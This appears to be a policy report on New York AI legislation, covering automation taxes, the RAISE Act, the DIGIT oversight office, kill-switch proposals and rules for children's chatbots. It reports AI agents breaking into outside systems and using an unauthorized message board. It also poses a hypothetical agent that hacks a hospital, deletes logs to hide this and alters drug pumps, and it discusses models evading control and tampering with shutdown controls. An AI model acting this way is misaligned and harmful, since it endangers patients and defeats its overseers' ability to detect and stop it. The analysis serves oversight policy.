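The main argument for the tax is that when software replaces an employee, governments lose revenue and at the same time must spend more to help her. The surcharge would replace that revenue for a year. Another argument is that the tax would make the treatment of people and machines fairer. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the effective tax rate on labor was above 25%, compared with about 5% on equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts. A company may therefore automate a job even when employing a person would cost about the same before tax.

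But the surcharge is a clumsy way to correct that. A company could avoid it by leaving vacancies unfilled, and new companies that never hired clerks would owe nothing. Burke's bill also doesn't set the money aside for the people who lost their jobs. The surcharge would, however, give companies a sensible incentive to move clerks to other duties, because those that did would not pay it.

Hinchey's bill, the New York State Senate's *New York workforce stabilization act* (2025), would instead impose a surcharge of 2% of business income on a corporation if automation led it to dismiss, or substantially cut the hours of, a minimum number of employees. The minimum is 25 for employers with 100 to 250 employees and rises to 250 for those with more than 1,000. The money would go to retraining, other workforce programs or the unemployment fund. The state could waive the surcharge for businesses facing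 a labor shortage, some farm producers and small businesses that need automation to survive.

The tax is based on income, so it has little connection to the harm to workers. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees and $100 million in business income. It would owe nothing for dismissing 249 people and $2 million for dismissing 250, or $8,000 per worker. It would still owe $2 million if it dismissed 1,500. A company that made a loss that year would owe nothing.

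The bill would impose a second 2% surcharge on any corporation that uses AI for "data mining", which it defines to include searches of electronic databases. Almost any large company with modern software would have to pay this surcharge, even one that was hiring. New York's ordinary corporate tax on business income is 6.5% or 7.25%, so each surcharge would be a substantial increase.

Both bills also depend on companies admitting that technology replaced workers. By mid-May, no employer had ticked the automation box on a layoff notice, even though doing so cost nothing. Taxing companies that admit it would give them another reason to blame the economy, and could make the figures the state hopes to collect under the AI Labor Information Act unreliable.

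May's bill would make employers pay for 90 days of work, wages or retraining, without imposing a tax. New York State Senate's *automation displacement protection act* (2025) would require employers to give notice when AI or other automation will affect 25 employees or a quarter of the workforce, whichever is less. The 90 days start when the company gives notice, so the worker gets three months in all. Employers that broke the rules would lose access to state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years.

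None of the three bills seems close to passing. LegiList's *A 3719* (2025) shows Burke's bill in the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee, with no action since 7 January 2026. LegiList's *A 5429* shows the Assembly version of Hinchey's bill in the Labor Committee, also with no action since that date. May's bill got a little further, moving to the Assembly's Codes Committee on 28 April, according to FastDemocracy's *A 9533* (2026). New York's bills expire at the end of each two-year session, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027.

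### Bores's AI dividend

Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, proposed the AI dividend, a plan for Congress, in April 2026 while running for the US House of Representatives. Payments would begin only if AI seriously damaged employment. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes him comparing the plan to fire insurance. The money would fund direct payments, training and education, and AI oversight.

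In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores lists three possible triggers for payments: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, falling relative pay in the affected industries, and fast AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth. Setting the triggers in advance is meant to keep politicians from arguing over each payment.

The first is a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Developers already count tokens because they usually charge business customers by the token, so this tax would be much easier to collect than a tax on displacement. Revenue would also grow automatically as companies used more AI. But a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses would pay on the same terms as a bank that uses it to replace clerks. Tokens are also an unreliable measure of work, since one model may need ten times as many as another for the same task.

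The federal government would also take warrants in the leading AI companies. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Suppose a share costs $100 today and the warrant's price is $500. If the share reaches $900, the government makes $400 on each one, and if it never passes $500, the warrant is worth nothing. The public would collect only if the companies became extraordinarily valuable, which Bores expects if they succeed in replacing human labor. But the government would then profit from the success of companies it is supposed to regulate. The payout also might not match job losses, because a company could become very valuable without replacing many people, or replace many people while competition kept its profits low.

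Third, Bores would change the tax code to make hiring cheaper and to let companies write off less of their AI investment when it leads to less work. The finding that the tax code favors software over people supports this proposal. Deciding which investments lead to less work would be as hard as deciding which layoffs AI caused.

Bores argues convincingly for acting early, since companies will be harder to tax once they have more money and influence. Axios reports that political groups with funding from AI billionaires were already spending heavily to defeat him. His premise that AI executives want to replace all human labor is more debatable. In *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), Anthropic says it is "not seeking job displacement", although it takes seriously the possibility that AI becomes a general substitute for human labor. Like Bores, it considers sharing the gains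 the central challenge.

One weakness of the triggers that matters for New York is that slower hiring of young office workers would barely move the national share of people working or looking for work. The dividend might therefore pay nothing while many young graduates struggled to start careers. That share also falls as the population ages, regardless of AI.

Kinder objects to the related idea of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. She asked Platformer why anyone would keep building houses or staffing hospitals if the payment were large enough to replace a software engineer's salary. Her argument is good against very large payments but weak against small ones. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for people who lose jobs to AI, as well as a small payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector.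 The government could raise that payment if jobs became scarce throughout the economy.

Kinder would require companies that cut young workers to pay for apprenticeships in office professions. This is the only idea from a commission member so far that deals directly with the hiring slowdown. Like similar proposals, it would miss companies that stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone.

### Faster adoption, or a say in it

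Business groups mostly want the state to help companies use AI sooner. They argue that companies that fall behind will lose customers to competitors elsewhere, and their employees will lose their jobs anyway. The Emerging Technology Advisory Board made a similar case for the whole state when it urged Hochul to make New York a leader in AI, though it acknowledged that the effects on the workforce were uncertain.

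This argument is easiest to make for small companies, since they have few staff to cut. The state offered up to $280,000 for one center to teach AI to small businesses across New York, according to a solicitation on the procurement site BidNet Direct. This appears to be the role that went to Welcome to Chinatown. In April, New York SBDC's *New Small Business AI Growth Academy Launches on Long Island* (2026) announced a similar program for companies with 20 or fewer full-time employees, started by a Long Island business association with support from Google's charitable arm. Google sells AI, so it gains from such programs whatever happens to the companies' staff.

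Business proposals for helping displaced workers tend to rely on tax credits. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants credits for companies that train their staff, more apprenticeships, and savings accounts that workers could use for education throughout their careers. Its *Business Plan for America* would also tie some education funding to whether students finish and what they then earn. That condition is worth copying because results differ so much between courses. Tax credits, however, can pay companies for training they would have provided anyway.

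Unions want to be consulted before AI is introduced. The Public Employees Federation (PEF), which represents professional staff in state government, held its third meeting on AI on 2 June 2026. Its president, Wayne Spence, said that AI "must not come at the price of union jobs" and should "augment" members' work, according to PEF (2026). The state's chief information officer told the meeting that many of the state's common applications already included AI.

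PEF is in a better position than most unions. The state has to negotiate with it over working conditions, and a law that Hochul signed in December 2024 restricts agencies' use of automated decision-making systems to displace employees. Private-sector unions can bargain over AI under federal law, but most office workers at private companies do not have a union. An agreement that protects every current employee may also lead the employer to hire fewer new ones, which would hurt young workers, who are already losing out.

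### The SCSP–NVIDIA task force's recommendations

While the FutureWorks Commission was finishing its work, a national task force published 19 recommendations on the same subject. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank focused on technology and national competitiveness, organized the task force with the chipmaker NVIDIA. SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* presents the findings and calls for action within 12 to 24 months. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) summarizes the proposals for workers.

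| Area | Recommendations | Main proposals | Nearest equivalent in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1 | A federal partnership combining data from companies, states and schools | The layoff-notice question and the AI Labor Information Act |
| Access to AI | 3 | AI tools for rural schools, libraries and job centers; shared computing; cheaper accounts for students and small businesses | The small-business center and Empire AI |
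| Education | 6 | AI lessons in schools; AI skills for every graduate; paid work as part of a degree | AI Prep for Jobs, on a small scale |
| Worker adaptation and shared prosperity | 9 | Paid entry-level residencies; changes to unemployment insurance; AI adjustment assistance; learning accounts; help with moving; an AI Prosperity Fund | Higher unemployment benefits; the rest has no state program |

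The task force and Hochul agree on training and access, which few people oppose. The task force goes further in supporting individual workers. Its paid residencies would help young people get a first job, which almost nothing in New York's plans does. According to EconoTimes, the task force thinks companies won't do enough of this themselves because new employees may leave before the company benefits from training them, and because AI is taking over the routine work on which beginners used to learn.

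Like Bores, the task force wants the government to choose measurable thresholds in advance and expand support when the labor market crosses them. SCSP also says the country lacks good real-time data on AI and jobs, so the government would have to wait for better figures or rely on poor ones. Thresholds based on young people's employment in particular occupations would detect the present problem much sooner than thresholds based on the overall unemployment rate.

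The task force is vaguest about money. Its AI Prosperity Fund would pay for training, help for people changing jobs, and programs that encourage employers to keep staff. The money could come from existing workforce programs, the AI industry or other government revenue, and the task force set no amount. Taking money from existing programs would leave less for current trainees, while a levy on the AI industry could fall on NVIDIA and its customers. NVIDIA would benefit if millions more students and small businesses used AI, though that does not make the proposals wrong.

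The FutureWorks Commission could still draw on this report before its deadline at the end of December. It probably can't wait for advice from the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, a bipartisan project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, two Washington research organizations. The project's co-chairs, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Republican House speaker Paul Ryan, launched it in 2026 and gave it about a year to write plans for several possible futures, so its advice will probably arrive after Hochul has submitted her 2027 budget.

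## The RAISE Act and the state's new AI oversight office

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act addresses Hochul's other concern, the danger from the most capable models. From 1 January 2027, developers of frontier models must publish how they manage catastrophic risk and must report serious incidents to the state. The Act gives New York no power to test a model before release or to block a dangerous one.

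The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Hochul signed it on 19 December, after legislative leaders agreed to change it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The amending bill, A.9449, repealed the earlier text and replaced it.

### Who has to comply

The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is a single calculation such as a multiplication. A chip that does 400 trillion useful calculations a second would take about 7,900 years to do that many, and a data center with 30,000 such chips would take about three months.

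The total includes later training as well as the first run. A developer might train a model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, then use another 0.3 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model is a frontier model.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the large penalties apply only to large developers.

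| Hypothetical company | Revenue | Model | Duties for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | All of them |
| A again | $20 billion | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | None |
| B | $80 million | 2 × 10²⁶ | A short public report at release, incident reports and honest statements about catastrophic risk |
| C | $2 billion | 0.9 × 10²⁶, its largest | None |

The Act covers models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a company in San Francisco has to comply if New Yorkers use its model. It exempts academic research at the state's universities and the Empire AI consortium.

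### Models below the threshold

The second row of the table describes a real problem. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote on 4 December that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic has since clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). New York counts that training too, so the models are below the state's threshold.

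Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer, because "most" implies that at least one of its models exceeded the threshold. A commenter on the same post guesses that Mythos and Fable did. Anthropic would then have to register and publish a safety framework, but only for models above the threshold. If a model below it broke into a hospital's computers, the Act would not require Anthropic to tell the state.

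The gap will probably widen as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose a model needs 4 × 10²⁶ operations today, and the amount needed for the same ability halves every year. In two years, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10²⁶ operations, which is not above the threshold. The Act would then not cover a company that had never trained a bigger model, however much revenue it had.

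Lowering the number would help only for a while. One alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use it to set common limits for themselves. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

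A simpler fix would be to extend incident reporting to all general-purpose models from large frontier developers, which will have reporting staff and procedures anyway. This change would still miss company C in the table, so the legislature would also need some test of what a model can do.

### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer has to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it reviews those precautions before release. It must also cover outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

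Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in the Act. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
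- evade the control of its developer or user.

Each company, rather than the state, writes its own safety standard, but breaking a published promise is a violation. A developer that promises outside testing before every release can be fined for skipping it, while one that promises testing "where appropriate" faces much less risk of a fine. The Act therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely. It limits this somewhat by requiring detail, a yearly review, and a published justification within 30 days of any material change.

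A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators when it releases a new frontier model. The system cards many developers already publish with their models meet this requirement if they contain this information. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

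Some of the risk arises before a model's release, while only the developer's own staff are using it. Large developers must therefore send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. News reports call these filings quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk, but the filings do not cover models in public use.

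### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose a large frontier developer internally uses an agent, built on a model above the threshold, to write software. On Friday, 8 January 2027, a week after the Act takes effect, an engineer notices something odd.

| Time | What happens | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 9 a.m. | The agent's activity log does not match the company's network records | Nothing yet, since a software fault could explain it |
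| Friday, 3 p.m. | The engineer finds that the agent broke into a hospital's network and deleted log entries to hide it | The company now has good reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred, so it has 72 hours to tell the state |
| Saturday, 10 a.m. | Staff discover that the agent changed the settings on drug pumps | Patients could die, so the company has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police |
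| Sunday, 10 a.m. | | The 24 hours end |
| Sunday, noon | The company's lawyers formally conclude that this was a critical safety incident | No extra time, on the safest reading |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | | The 72 hours end |

Lawyers might disagree about Sunday noon. The Act gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred "or" from learning enough to reasonably believe it has. A company could argue that it may count from either point, which would give it until Wednesday. That reading would give companies more time if their lawyers were slow to determine that an incident had occurred, and a court would probably reject it.

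Monday's report only has to give the date of the incident, a plain description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The company can add details later. The Act does not require the company to tell the hospital, switch off the agent or explain how it will prevent another incident.

The state office must review the incident report and consider passing it to the attorney general. The public cannot obtain the report under the Freedom of Information Law. Unless someone else reveals the incident, New Yorkers might first learn of it from the office's annual report, due from January 2028, and only as part of anonymous totals.

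Missing Monday's deadline could cost the company up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if it had broken the Act before. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue would have to meet the same deadlines, but the Act sets no penalty for missing them.

### Would the summer's break-ins have counted?

The hypothetical agent's deleted log entries matter more than its break-in because deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no actual harm. The other kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and theft of the model or loss of control over it that kills or injures someone. Deception counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

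The break-ins of summer 2026 apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so they would have had to qualify as deception to require a report. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, but it is debatable whether that deceived OpenAI or showed a greater risk of catastrophe. New York might therefore have received no mandatory reports of the events that led Hochul to talk about shutting AI systems down.

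The bill that passed in June 2025 defined safety incidents more loosely. It included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. Several of the break-ins would have been much more likely to qualify under that definition.

### What changed before the final version

In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the bill close to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). They also added a revenue test and lowered the penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York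 Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Dangerous models | Developers may not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
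| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No special rule |
| Highest penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Existing agencies | A new office, with registration and fees |

The biggest change was the removal of the ban. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) describes the result as a watered-down law that only requires companies to give a warning in their safety plans. This slightly understates what the final version requires, since companies must also describe their precautions and follow their own plans. But a developer can now publish an alarming risk assessment and still release the model without violating the Act, provided its own framework allows the release.

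The earlier bill's rule on smaller models would also have been useful, because it would have covered some of the models that now fall below the threshold. Developers often train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation, and the smaller model can be nearly as capable while using far less computing power.

The amendments also added a dedicated office, a public register and regular reports on risks inside companies. The office's power to write rules may turn out to matter more than the earlier bill's higher fines, which were still small for a company spending billions on data centers.

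### New York and California

Davis Polk notes that the computing threshold is the same in both states, as is the revenue test. The main differences are in reporting and enforcement, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) compares several of them.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2027 | January 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
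| Highest penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| Registration and fees | Yes | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers in the law itself | No | Yes |

In the hospital example, California's report would be due on 23 January, 12 days after New York's. Most large developers will have to comply with both laws, so New York's deadline will in practice apply nationwide.

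The main thing both laws lack is a requirement for independent audits. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, that does require them and takes effect in 2027. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a system for auditing the safety of AI models, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). New York will mostly rely on what developers report about themselves.

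### DIGIT

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will run the Act. It is part of the Department of Financial Services and answers to the department's superintendent. The department has long supervised banks and insurers, and already requires them to report cyberattacks within 72 hours.

Hochul first proposed DIGIT in her January 2026 State of the State address as a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance". National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) lists online safety, social media, chatbots and algorithmic pricing among the subjects it was to coordinate. If DIGIT takes on all of these with a small staff, it could have little time for frontier models.

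On 21 September Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, who became deputy director and will oversee the Act's rollout. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school. Spangler reports that he used to head compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California.

He is well qualified to check whether companies have filed the right documents, but judging whether a company's precautions would stop a model from helping someone build a weapon takes engineers and biologists. It is unclear how many DIGIT will have, and the state does not appear to have published a staffing plan or budget for the office.

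Large frontier developers will pay for DIGIT's work on the Act. The Department of Financial Services will divide the cost among them "pro rata", but the Act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models or something else. If the work cost $6 million a year and eight companies split it equally, each would pay $750,000. A company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford that, so a lack of funding should not keep DIGIT from hiring experts, but state salaries may, because AI developers pay much more.

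DIGIT can also get help from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Hochul launched on 10 November at Binghamton University. The center has $55 million in donations and capital funding. According to Chip Dispatch, it will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. But the Act does not require developers to give DIGIT or the center access to unreleased models, so the center's researchers will need a developer's cooperation to test a model before its release.

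Starting in January 2028, DIGIT must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders on incidents and developments in frontier safety. The report can recommend changes to the Act, such as a new definition of a frontier model. Hochul could propose a new definition sooner, in January 2027, without waiting for the first report.

DIGIT can make some changes without the legislature, because it can write rules to carry out the Act and require more reporting, for example on what a company did after an incident. It could use that power to make the developer in the hospital example explain how it would prevent another break-in.

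### How registration has gone

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). They must give their names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and renew the filing every two years. The Act does not require the filing to include anything about the models themselves.

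DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed. No list seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company has registered. An empty list would mean little before the deadline, because companies have no reason to file early.

A large developer must register to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Registration is the closest thing in the Act to a license, but DIGIT cannot refuse it because a model is dangerous. Under the part of the Act reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or $365,000 for a full year, on top of the fees it owes. The attorney general might also be able to seek the larger penalties by treating the registration as a document the company failed to submit. In its report on the portal, Chip Dispatch said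 a state spokesperson had declined to explain how New York would pursue companies that did not register.

The register will be an early test of the computing threshold. If a company known for a leading model is missing from the register in January, it may be breaking the law, or it may have trained all its models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders could struggle to tell which, because the Act does not require developers to publish how much computing they used.

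### The attorney general and the whistleblower portal

Only the attorney general, Letitia James, can sue for the penalties of up to $1 million and $3 million. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act, but they keep their rights under other laws. On 17 November James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, which will lead enforcement under Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her Economic Justice Division. The unit, which was still hiring, will also deal with scams, privacy and chatbots, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), a report on FingerLakes1.com.

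Her office may have trouble finding violations. If the developer in the hospital example didn't report the incident, probably only its own employees would know. James's whistleblower portal is meant for them. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), anyone with inside knowledge can use the portal, anonymously if they like, and her September alert about it did not name a company or an investigation.

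The portal is useful even before January and for models below the threshold, because James can act on tips under older laws. New York's SHIELD Act requires companies to protect personal data with reasonable security, and her office can also pursue fraud and hacking.

The RAISE Act does not protect employees who risk their careers by reporting. An early 2025 version would have banned large developers from retaliating, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee, according to Whistleblower Network News. It would also have required independent audits. New York's general labor law does protect employees who report activity they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial danger to the public. A worker who reports something alarming but lawful, such as a weak safety test, may find it harder to show that this protection applies.

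### What the industry objected to

Lobbying groups for technology companies opposed the RAISE Act, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Leading the Future, a political group with money from technology investors, made the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, its first target in the 2026 congressional elections.

When the bill passed in June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Its Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, told the news site TechCrunch that he had designed it not to apply to small companies. Gounardes has the stronger argument now that the main duties start at $500 million in revenue. A small company that trains a frontier model still has to report incidents, but a report takes only a few paragraphs.

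Others warned that developers might withhold their best models from New York. Bores saw no economic reason for them to do so. Developers have kept releasing models in California since a law with similar duties took effect there in January 2026, which supports his view.

Opponents also object to having different rules in every state. A White House official told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation, an argument the Trump administration also uses for overriding such laws. The final Act partly addresses this objection. It follows California's definitions, and if the federal government adopts reporting rules at least as strict, DIGIT can let developers follow the federal rules and send the state a copy of their reports. The remaining differences are small, since a company that can meet New York's 72-hour deadline can also meet California's 15-day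 one.

A better objection is that the Act mostly requires what leading developers already do. The legislature accepted this in the Act's opening findings, which describe safety frameworks as an established industry practice, but replied that not every developer discloses enough, or in a consistent form. The Act also differs from a voluntary promise because a company can be fined for breaking it. On 29 September, the day Hochul met her commission, leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier safety with President Trump. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the accord among that month's voluntary measures. Senate Republicans had meanwhile blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

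Some supporters of regulation want lawmakers to go further. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told IAPP that New York's and California's laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line".

### Hochul's kill switch

At the September event for Gilman's appointment, Hochul raised the possibility of a kill switch that either AI companies or the government might control, according to Edwards. The idea was surprising because she had removed the ban on releasing dangerous models the previous December. She has not published a proposal.

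The most specific version is a bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed in Congress in July. It would require developers to be able to slow down, pause or completely turn off any AI system it covers, Spangler reports. Slowing a system down, or throttling it, could mean letting it handle ten requests a minute instead of 1,000. After the Hugging Face break-in, another House Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models to a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

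A developer that runs a model on its own computers can already stop it by shutting down the programs or cutting off users' access. A legal duty would still be useful, because stopping thousands of copies quickly takes preparation. Someone has to know where all the copies are running, have the authority to stop them at any hour, and have practiced doing it. The model also has to be kept away from the controls, because an agent with access to the computers that run it might be able to change those controls.

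In the hospital example, a shutdown on Friday afternoon would have stopped the agent from doing anything more, but it would not have reset the drug pumps or removed any program the agent had left on the hospital's network. Good monitoring is at least as important as the shutdown switch, because nobody knew about the break-in before 3 p.m. and so had no reason to use the switch until then.

A shutdown duty is least effective for models that developers let people download, because the developer cannot switch off every copy once thousands of people have one. The developer cannot switch off a stolen model either. A state could ban downloadable releases above some level of danger, but that would be a much bigger step than requiring a shutdown switch, and would bring back the kind of ban that Hochul removed.

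Shutting down a widely used model would also harm the hospitals, banks and software companies that depend on it, since they would lose it without warning. A developer would therefore hesitate, especially if the evidence was unclear and competitors stayed online. The Lieu–Moran bill, as Lieu's office describes it, requires only the ability to shut a system down. Any New York version would have to specify who decides to use it, on what evidence, and whether the state can order a shutdown when the company refuses. Throttling would make the decision easier, since a company could slow a suspicious system for a few hours while its engineers investigated.

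DIGIT probably cannot require a kill switch by regulation, because its rulemaking power covers only carrying out the Act and requesting more information. Hochul would need the legislature to pass the requirement in a bill or the budget. Under its existing powers, DIGIT could ask developers to report whether they can shut their models down and how long it takes. From January, any large developer that describes a shutdown procedure in its safety framework must follow it or risk a penalty.

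## Limits on children's chatbots, AI toys and large data centers

The final RAISE Act omits an earlier version's ban on releasing dangerous models, but Hochul approved three other measures in 2026 that impose prohibitions. From 1 January 2027, companies may not let chatbots pose as a friend to New Yorkers under 18. From 22 February, nobody may sell children's toys that contain companion chatbots. In July 2026, Hochul also ordered a one-year halt to new large data centers.

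State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, introduced the chatbot bill in January. She wrote it with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of technology, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* (2026). The bill passed the Assembly unanimously in June, and Hochul signed it on 28 October, six days before the election.

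### What chatbots may not do with children

The law covers almost any generative AI system that people can write or talk to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes ChatGPT and homework helpers as well as apps that simulate a girlfriend. News reports usually describe the law more narrowly, as a rule for companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship. The main exemptions are for customer service, for research and technical tools that cannot discuss anything else, and for systems a business uses internally.

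The bill as passed, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve unsafe features. Nine of them describe specific behavior:

| The chatbot may not | Example of a reply the law would probably forbid |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human, alive or has emotions | "I was lonely while you were at school" |
| Imply a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | "As your therapist, I'd wait" |
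| Present personal opinions or make emotional appeals | "Please don't go yet" |
| Flatter the user | "You're smarter than all your teachers" |
| Ask about feelings when the user hasn't raised them | "Are you sad today?" in the middle of a math problem |
| Use health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | A mention of last week's breakup |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | "Let's keep this between us" |
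| Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Praise for skipping meals |
| Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit material | Sexual role-play |

The chatbot also may not deceive children about being a machine or prioritize keeping them engaged over its safety limits. The twelfth item lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

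Some of these rules affect how a chatbot phrases an answer. If a student asks which of two essays is better, the chatbot can explain that the second has stronger evidence, but it would be safer not to say that it prefers the second. The chatbot can still reply sympathetically to a girl who writes that she is sad. It could not start the next day's conversation by asking whether she feels better, because that would be an unprompted question about her emotions and use personal information from an earlier session.

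The memory rule could also work against the law's purpose. If a boy mentions suicide on Monday, the chatbot is not allowed to use that information on Tuesday, even to answer a question about medicines more cautiously. An exception for preventing harm would fix this, but the bill as passed doesn't have one.

### How a company is supposed to know who is under 18

A company may offer the twelve features to a user only if it does not know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to check. Until a user passes an age check, the company must treat that user as a child.

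| User | What the company may offer |
|---|---|
| A 30-year-old who passes an age check | The full version |
| A 30-year-old who refuses the check | The restricted version |
| A 15-year-old who says she is 15 | The restricted version |
| A 15-year-old who fools an approved check | The full version, unless the company learns her age |

Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reports that companies must verify users' ages from 1 January. The law's text is a little less strict, because a company that gives everyone the restricted version doesn't need to check ages. For a homework app, that may be the easiest way to comply.

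The attorney general's rules will determine which methods of checking age are acceptable. If those rules aren't in force, the company must use a reasonable method that is hard to get around. It can take a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. It must also offer at least two methods, one of which must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. For example, an outside service could confirm that a user is over 18 without giving the company their name.

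The Business Council, a lobbying group for New York employers, objects that the law contradicts itself. Its memo against an earlier version of the bill, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, points out that the definition of a minor depends on the company's "actual knowledge" of a user's age, while another part requires the company to find out that age. The Council prefers California's earlier chatbot law, which protects users the company knows are children and doesn't require it to check everyone's age.

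The two conditions are compatible, though. The second is useful because, if only actual knowledge mattered, a company's safest policy would be never to ask.

The privacy objection is stronger. Millions of adults will have to prove their age or accept a chatbot with no memory for personal matters, and some of them tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. The law requires companies to delete age-check information immediately and bars them from using it for anything else, with exceptions for other legal duties. That reduces the risk, but users can't easily confirm that the information is gone.

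### What a violation could cost

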